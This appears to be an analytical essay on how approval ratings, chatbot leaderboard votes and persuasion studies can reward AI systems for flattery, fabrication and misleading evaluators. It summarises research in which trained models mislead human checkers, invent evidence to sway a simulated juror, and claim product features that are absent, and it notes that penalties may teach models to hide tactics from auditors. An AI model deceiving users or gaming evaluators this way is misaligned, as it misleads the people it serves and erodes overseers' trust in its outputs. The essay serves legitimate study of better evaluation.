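The penalty has to account for claims the checker misses. If an invented anecdote adds half a point to the rating and a checker catches 80% of them, the deduction must exceed 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63 points, for inventing one to lower the expected score. Ibrahim and colleagues have published classifiers that could help, in which three language models vote on whether a message shows each behavior. For most behaviors, more than 85% of their positive labels were right. That figure doesn't measure how many cases they missed, which the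 size of the deduction depends on. The checker should also read whole conversations, because for nine of the 14 behaviors in the study, at least half of the first appearances came after the chatbot's first reply.

Fiction should be exempt from the penalty. A tavern keeper in a game can claim to have four sisters, because the player knows the character is made up. The penalty should apply to what a system says about itself, and to a character's claims only if users could mistake them for the system's own.

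### What disclosure laws require

Law in the European Union and California now gives evaluators another reason to tell raters the truth. The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). CMS, a law firm, says providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless a reasonably informed person would already realize it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Some systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to Mondaq, to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

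California's main rule covers companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship. Under the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), the operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. Minors also get reminders every three hours. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) lists exclusions for customer service bots and for game characters that can only discuss the game. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that the governor signed two laws in September 2026 that amend SB 243, mainly by adding protections for children.

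An older California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something, according to Legilist's *AB 1609* page. AB 1609 would make businesses with more than $500 million in revenue disclose their customer service chatbots. The governor had not yet signed it on 15 September, according to Tobey and colleagues, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists it as signed.

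In many cases, the product's users should therefore know that they are hearing a machine, and scores from raters who don't know may not predict how those users will respond. If raters who haven't been told keep taking a companion chatbot for a person, its operator also has good evidence that a notice is required under the California test.

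## Preference votes and approval ratings

In preference votes, people choose the answer they think is better, not the one that seems more human, so the votes come closer to measuring what developers want. But voters can only reward what they notice, and developers also train models on the votes, so a mistake that many voters share can shape the next model.

### Turning votes into scores

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, each vote compares only two models, and some pairs rarely or never meet. The site therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a single score. On the leaderboard's scale, if models A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the predicted probability that A wins a vote is

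$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}.$$

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. A 60% win rate corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. That puts A about 140 points above C, so the formula predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C, even if nobody has compared them.

Small score gaps mean little because a 10-point lead corresponds to winning only 51.4% of votes. Where many models have similar scores, one can fall several places by losing slightly more often.

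### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. A version of it ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this was an "experimental chat version", not the one Meta released. Chatbot Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

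The site's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. They wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference", and said they were updating their policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). The experimental version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

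A drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in votes, since many of the scores were close together. We also can't tell from the ranks whether the experimental version was less accurate or only chattier. But Meta tuned a model for votes and it won them, which is a clear case of selection on a judged score.

The current policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that enters a model before its release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. This rules out a repeat of the Maverick substitution, but a company can still tune the model it releases to please voters, or test several anonymous variants and release the one that does best.

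Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the month before Llama 4 came out. They argue that picking the best of many scores inflates leaderboard results. LMArena, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes arrive. Eleven points would raise a 50% win rate to 51.6%. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the critics work for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

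New votes correct for luck, as LMArena says, but they don't remove the advantage of a variant that is better at pleasing voters, because it will keep pleasing them. LMArena also argues that any sizable gain has to come from "substantial model improvements", but the Maverick case suggests otherwise, unless an improvement means whatever voters prefer.

### What style control can remove

Before the Maverick case, the site's researchers had already tried to separate how an answer looks from what it contains. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only style feature, the log-odds that A wins become

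$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z, \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}.$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' scores, and $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two answers in tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much voters favor longer answers, and the researchers estimate it from all the votes together.

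Suppose two models are equally good, but A writes 600 tokens and B writes 200, so $z$ is 0.5. If $\gamma$ is 0.8 (an invented value), A gains 0.4 in log-odds and wins about 60% of the votes. Ordinary scoring would put A about 70 points ahead. Style control attributes the lead to length and gives the models equal scores.

The full version also counts headers, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With style control on, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

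Style control lowered Meta's experimental Maverick only from second place to fifth. Tone may explain some of its remaining advantage. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later controlled for emojis and emotional tone as well, and the experimental Maverick again lost places. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

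One weakness of the method is that style and quality can be correlated. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and often better, so adjusting for length may remove some of the credit the answer deserves. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomized trials in which researchers would vary the length themselves.

The more serious weakness is that style control adjusts only for features that somebody has listed and can count, such as the number of headers. It doesn't adjust for an invented statistic, a missing caveat or a quotation out of context. To control for false claims, the organizers would have to fact-check every answer, and they would then have a better score than the vote. Developers who selected on the style-controlled score would still reward any form of persuasion that the controls leave out.

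### What happens when models train on approval

Open-ended votes have no answer key, so they can't show how often voters pick a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the first direct experiment on this with human judges. They trained models to win approval on two tasks with known answers, then compared how people judged the models' answers before and after training.

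In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

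The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of similar answers about passages. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

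| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved | All verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely improved. In the programming task, approval and wrong verdicts rose by almost the same amount, so if correctness had stayed exactly the same, nearly all of the extra approval would have gone to broken programs. In the reading task with task-specific judgments, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase.

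The models misled people in several ways. Before this training, the reading model already fabricated evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Afterwards, the model produced authoritative-looking statistics, quoted passages selectively, and stopped arguing for both answers at once. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on their own tests. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but programs from that model usually failed the evaluator's first test.

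Evaluator laziness doesn't explain the results, since evaluators used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

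The time limit is the main reason for caution. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people well over ten minutes to read, so the evaluators could only search them. Wen and colleagues point out that people who vote on chatbots often spend even less time, perhaps a minute. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, yet the language model trained with it still learned to mislead hurried evaluators. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether evaluators with an hour would have caught the errors. The models were also small, with seven billion parameters.

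### The GPT-4o update

Flattery can win a rater's approval without any false statement that the rater could check. OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and soon withdrew it. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began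 restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't describe a test with only the thumbs signal removed. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but this hasn't been proven. There is stronger evidence that the measurements failed, because the A/B tests, which included thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, favored an update that OpenAI withdrew within days. The company has since said it will block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the A/B tests look good.

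### Preference data don't always favor flattery

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used three collections of human choices to test whether people simply prefer flattery and RLHF teaches it, as the GPT-4o case might suggest. The researchers, who work at Meta, point out that agreement is sycophantic only if the user's claim doesn't deserve it. They had a language model judge whether each claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On a sample of 299 answers, the model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human labelers 92% of the time.

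The main measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices of the more helpful answer, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
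| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This describes HH-RLHF and Community Alignment well but Chatbot Arena less well, because voters there favored agreement more strongly on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones.

Arena voters write their own prompts, so some may have been judging replies to their own mistaken claims, which could explain the Arena figure. But the three collections differ in many other ways, and the two answers in an Arena vote usually come from different models, so voters may have had better reasons for their choice.

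A small average preference can still matter because even weak selection spreads a behavior that earns above-average reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much sycophancy each collection would produce.

The researchers also found that sycophancy can come from other sources. They asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." Small models trained on criteria for 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on criteria for the opposite values. The researchers picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, so a typical value would probably have less effect.

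Putting a short profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A developer who stopped using human votes would therefore still have to test for sycophancy.

### Deception or drift?

A model that misleads raters may represent its answer as wrong, or it may only have learned to give answers whose faults people miss. Wen and colleagues' results fit either explanation. They tested their model with a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and it did little better than chance. The same kind of probe had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues' model may not have represented its errors as errors, or the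 probe may have measured the wrong signal.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, but can see only the price. The assistant sees a table that lists the desired feature as present, absent or unspecified. When the feature was unspecified, training the assistant to satisfy customers increased how often it claimed the product had the feature from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the feature was absent, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

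Claiming a feature is fabrication if the assistant's prompt doesn't specify whether it exists, but it looks much more like deception if the prompt says the feature is absent, because the claim then contradicts the prompt and serves the objective the assistant was trained on. To check what the model represented as true, the researchers asked it separately about the feature in a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They conclude that training left these beliefs mostly unchanged but made the model less committed to reporting them.

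Liang and colleagues describe this as indifference to truth, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. They measure it with the index $1 - |r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement. The index is near 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs, and near 1 if they are unrelated.

But indifference doesn't rule out deception. An assistant that answered "yes" to nearly every question would score close to 1 and contradict its own beliefs about every missing feature. Under the definition used here, those answers would be deceptive even if the assistant had no plan to fool anyone.

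The experiment shows what a reward for satisfaction can do, but a language model simulated the customers during training, and real customers might have noticed more of the false claims.

### Seeded questions, more time and separate votes

Evaluators can track the false positive rate with little effort by mixing some questions with known answers into the ones people rate. The wrong answers should come from the current model, because errors can be much harder to spot after training. In Wen and colleagues' reading task with task-specific judgments, errors from the original model would have suggested a false positive rate of 41%, but the trained model's rate was 65%.

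Developers can't rely on the usual check of a reward model, whether it predicts people's choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly reversed 10% of the choices in a preference dataset, and the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Wu also showed 50 people the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and many explained why the rejected answer was better. Wu suggests asking raters how confident they are and having them state their criteria before they vote, but didn't test either change.

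More time should help when raters can't finish reading the material, but better evidence may help more. The students in the programming task could run the code, yet they approved almost half of the trained model's broken programs because their tests were much like the ones the model had learned to pass. A larger set of tests written by someone else would have caught many of these programs. For factual answers, raters could get the original sources instead of quotations the model selected.

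Organizers can also ask separately whether an answer is correct and whether the voter likes it. *Style Over Substance* (2025) supports this only in part. It found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately made language-model judges better at assessing factual accuracy, but it made no significant difference with crowdworkers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged only correctness, and the trained models still fooled them. Asking separately stops popularity from hiding errors in an average, but it doesn't help people who can't tell whether an answer is right. Organizers should therefore have someone with the answer key or the time to check judge correctness, and ask users whether they like the answer.

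### Rating the outcome

People who use an answer may discover faults they missed when they first read it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* that someone comparing two answers may choose the longer and friendlier one, but someone trying to fix a bug will prefer the one that fixes it.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method. A rating at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, and the assistant can raise that expectation with a false claim. In *RLHS*, a simulated customer decides whether to buy, learns whether the product meets the requirement, and only then rates the assistant. The assistant can't improve that simulated outcome by exaggerating, because the outcome doesn't depend on what it said about the product.

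They tested the method with 200 people in the same kind of shop. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given after the outcome. Everyone rated the assistant twice, before and after learning how the purchase had turned out.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
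| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. The assistant trained on immediate ratings left customers worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

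The assistants received almost the same immediate ratings, so a company that compared them with an ordinary satisfaction survey would have had no reason to avoid the harmful one. Their hindsight ratings were clearly different. Hindsight training in the shop also helped elsewhere, raising average scores on a set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered them slightly to 0.43.

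Real people took part in this experiment, but a language model had supplied the preferences used to train both assistants. Outcomes in the shop were also unusually easy to judge, since a screen either has 8K resolution or doesn't. The results of medical or career advice may take years to appear and may depend mostly on things other than the advice. Even in the shop, people who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating, so an assistant that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase could still get a high score.

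## Persuasion studies scored by change of belief

Persuasion studies score a speaker by how far the listener's belief moves toward a claim, whether or not the listener liked the conversation. A ten-point move toward a false claim counts as much as one toward a true claim. A speaker can honestly earn a high score when the claim is true, but the best honest score for a false claim is about zero, and a speaker who explains why it is false will score below that.

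### From the first rating to the follow-up

Probably the largest such study is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which the journal Science published in December 2025. It used this procedure:

1. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their views.
2. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with a model or to join a control group that had no persuasive conversation.
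3. The model argued for a fixed position. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.
4. Participants rated the same statements again.
5. In one of the experiments, the researchers contacted participants again a month later.

The control group is needed because people may change their answers simply from thinking about an issue twice. If people who talked with a model moved from 50 to 62 and the control group moved from 50 to 52, the model's effect would be 10 points, not 12. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) omitted the control group because, in earlier work, people who discussed an unrelated topic with a model barely changed their beliefs.

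The follow-up makes a bigger difference to the score. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, only 36–42% of the immediate effect remained, so a study that had stopped after the second rating would have reported more than twice the effect found at one month.

### Persuasion rose and accuracy fell

Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 models. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and giving a model information about the participant added only about 0.4 points. Persuasiveness rose more when models were trained to persuade (by as much as 51%) or given different instructions (by as much as 27%).

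The most persuasive instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective training method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This method selects for changes in human belief, and it raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, as much as a far larger version of GPT-4o.

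A language model with web access then fact-checked 466,769 of the models' claims. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers. Two of these three changes made models more persuasive, and both made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
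| Training on copies of persuasive conversations (same models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the best model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. In these most persuasive conditions, models made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation and 30.0% of them were inaccurate (29.7% in a July 2025 preprint), compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying these averages gives almost seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, and more than three times as many accurate claims.

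The inaccurate claims may not have been what persuaded people. When researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Across all conditions, models that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that a model that makes many claims eventually runs out of reliable facts and starts to use weaker ones.

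The fabrication condition is evidence that inaccuracy doesn't account for the whole gain in the most persuasive conditions. If it did, the 2.5-point increase in inaccuracy should have added about 1.2 points of persuasion. The reported result implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1.7 to 0.3, which excludes an effect that large. But the instruction to fabricate barely changed the model's behavior, so the result is a poor guide to what wholesale fabrication would do.

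The covariance rule implies that when a developer weakly selects for belief shift, inaccurate claims become more common, whether they persuade people themselves or only accompany what does. We cannot tell how much of this inaccuracy was deception, because nobody tested whether the models represented the claims as false.

### Training a model to win convictions

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models directly on belief shift and recorded what they learned to do. Their main task uses 1,221 trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A model plays the prosecutor and gets a fixed list of evidence. It argues for conviction over three rounds, and another language model, playing a juror, reports how probable it thinks the defendant's guilt is after each round. The prosecutor's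 instructions are to reveal evidence strategically but to be honest about what it presents.

The reward for a game is

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial belief in the defendant's guilt, $\mu_3$ is the belief after the third round, and $r_f$ is a score for using the right format. Inventing a witness costs nothing under this formula.

Wei and colleagues used a neutral juror, whose belief in guilt starts at 0.5, and a stubborn one, who starts at 0.1 and is instructed to discount weak arguments. Over 100 training steps against the stubborn juror, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with four billion parameters and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with eight billion. The largest possible shift is 0.90, and a shift of 0.86 leaves the juror about 96% sure of guilt. These averages cover 100 trials that the models hadn't trained on. Some of those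 trials presumably had weak evidence, so by the end of training the juror had almost stopped distinguishing strong cases from weak ones.

Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a London theft trial from before 1913, the smaller model cited "a public-house surveillance video", although the technology did not yet exist. Making the juror harder to persuade didn't reduce fabrication. By the end of training, the smaller model fabricated something in 73% of its games against the neutral juror and nearly all of its games against the stubborn one.

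After training, both models also fabricated substantially more in tasks they hadn't trained on, including persuading a buyer to view a house and giving a patient advice about nutrition. The larger model's number of fabrications more than doubled.

The researchers also tracked 11 tactics that they call misaligned. Some distort the facts, for example by giving false information or misrepresenting real evidence. Others pressure the juror, for example by making threats or telling the juror what probability to report. Across 8,800 games, false information, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to report were among the tactics most closely associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, after adjustment for the trial and the prompt. Training also increased these tactics the most, as the covariance rule would predict. Some legitimate tactics, including logical argument, were also associated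 with larger shifts, so a prosecutor could gain honestly too.

The same language model played the juror and identified the tactics. It could see the evidence list only when identifying tactics. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on tactics in 30 games, but they saw those verdicts before judging for themselves, which probably raised the agreement. None of the 30 games came from the models trained on belief shift alone.

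### Lying or failing to notice

A fabricated claim may be a lie or a mistake that the model doesn't recognize. To tell these apart, Wei and colleagues asked the models about their own fabrications. They took 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training, and asked each of these versions whether the claims were facts about the case.

They asked the question in two ways. In the "direct ask" probe, the model saw the case and the evidence but not the argument it had made. In the "in-role" probe, they replayed the conversation up to the turn before the fabrication, where the judge interrupted with the question and required a truthful answer. A model that rejects its own claim may have been lying when it made it, while one that accepts the claim may not have noticed that the evidence doesn't support it.

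As training went on, the models accepted more of the same fabrications as true, so they seemed to be getting worse at recognizing them. Later fabrications were easier to recognize, perhaps because they were more blatant. Models also accepted more fabrications in role than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was deception and some was hallucination, in which the model accepted its own fabrication as true.

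That conclusion is plausible, but the probes can't measure how much of each there was. A prosecutor who tells the judge that an invented note is real may believe it, or may be repeating a claim it knows is false. The probes also contained only fabricated claims, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" to everything would look as if it had become worse at spotting fabrications. The clearest evidence of deception would be a claim that the model makes to the juror but rejects while still in role, because the two contexts are nearly the same.

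### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. The audience, 20 simulated people all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between two versions of each message, so the score was a vote rather than a change of belief. In the method shown here, the models learned to write the winning messages and to predict the audience's comments.

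| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages flagged as false or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou's table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that competing for an audience consistently makes models less honest and more harmful. They correctly report a worrying 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but the increase was from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. In one case, the trained model gave a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of the reported 78. Qwen's misleading sales pitches went from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance, and its win rate hardly improved. Llama's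 social media posts became more accurate.

The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, education and income instead of a biography. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still became more common, but election disinformation didn't change on average.

### Neither training study used people

Wei et al. and El and Zou both trained their models against other language models, which probably rewarded fabrication more than training against people would have. The juror in the Old Bailey task couldn't see the evidence list and was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that anything revealed was "always true". A human juror would at least have wondered about the surveillance video. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and might penalize made-up facts.

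They did test one of their results on people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the simulated result. The gain in persuasion therefore carried over to humans, but the test doesn't show whether people would have rewarded the false claims, because only a few pitches contained any.

The closest human evidence is from Hackenburg and colleagues, who trained a reward model on real people's changes of belief. Using it to select replies increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.2 percentage points. But choosing the best of a dozen replies is much weaker selection than 100 steps of reinforcement learning, so training a model extensively to change real people's beliefs could have a much larger effect. Wen and colleagues' earlier experiments suggest this, because their models learned to fool human evaluators.

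### What reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to keep the prosecutor honest. They listed the allowed and forbidden tactics in its instructions. They fine-tuned it on arguments that used no forbidden tactics, written either by the model itself or by GPT-5.4-mini. They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic the auditing model found. They also trained it to recognize fabrications.

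| Method | Forbidden tactics per game, smaller model | Forbidden tactics per game, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training on belief shift** | | |
| List of tactics | −6% | −14% |
| List and the model's own clean arguments | −19% | −27% |
| List and GPT-5.4-mini's clean arguments | −45% | −16% |
| **After training on belief shift with the penalty** | | |
| List and penalty | −57% | −55% |
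| List, GPT-5.4-mini's clean arguments and penalty | −72% | −61% |
| **After training on belief shift and fabrication detection** | | |
| Detection training, compared with belief shift alone | About 0% | About 0% |

The first three methods wore off once the models trained on belief shift without a penalty. Some models correctly listed the forbidden tactics in their reasoning and then used them. The penalty worked better, but it reduced pressure tactics more than distortions of fact. It also made the models less persuasive. With the list and the penalty, the belief shift grew by about 25% during training, compared with 76% and 132% in the models trained on belief shift alone. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's arguments recovered some of the lost persuasiveness, with gains of 31% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger.

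The penalty counts kinds of tactic rather than individual claims, so a prosecutor that has invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without increasing the penalty. The reductions in the table use the same count, so the number of fabricated claims may have fallen by less. Penalizing each false claim would close this loophole, though any penalty can also teach a model to hide a tactic from the auditor instead of giving it up.

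Training the models to detect fabrications made them almost perfect at recognizing them, but they did not fabricate noticeably less. This counts against the idea that most of the fabrications were mistakes that a better-informed model would have avoided. However, the detection test seems to have consisted entirely of fabrications, so a model could have passed by always answering "false".

### Scoring true targets against false ones

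A better score needs to distinguish informing people from misleading them. One way is to assign each speaker true and false targets at random and subtract:

$$D = \Delta_{\text{true}} - \Delta_{\text{false}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ is the average movement toward the assigned target when it is true, and $\Delta_{\text{false}}$ is the same average when it is false. A speaker who can persuade people of any claim, true or false, scores about zero. Random assignment matters because speakers would otherwise pick the easier claims.

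Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran an experiment that can be scored by change of belief. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for getting quiz takers to choose the assigned answer.

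| Persuader | Assigned answer chosen, overall | When it was right | When it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.5% | 88.6% | 45.7% | 42.9 |
| Paid humans | 59.9% | 85.1% | 35.4% | 49.8 |

Claude scores higher than the human persuaders on the ordinary score but lower on the difference. The quiz takers' accuracy shows why the difference is more useful. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders raised and lowered it by 7.8 points. With half of the targets false, quiz takers would have done slightly better without Claude, while the human persuaders had no effect on average.

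Costello and colleagues also measured belief shift. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model instructed to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false, so arguing against them can stand in for arguing for a true claim.

| Model | Shift toward the truth | Shift toward the conspiracy | Difference | False claims when promoting the conspiracy |
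|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.0 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 11.0 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 9.2 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 | 82% |

Truth had no consistent advantage. In the first two experiments, participants also rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and less adversarial, and thought its arguments were stronger, so a satisfaction survey would have favored it.

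The difference score rewards a model for refusing to mislead. When told to promote a conspiracy, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The score subtracts this change, so the fall raises GPT-5.2's score and would put it first on this measure. The highest score an honest speaker can get is therefore also the highest score possible, at least if the speaker knows which targets are true.

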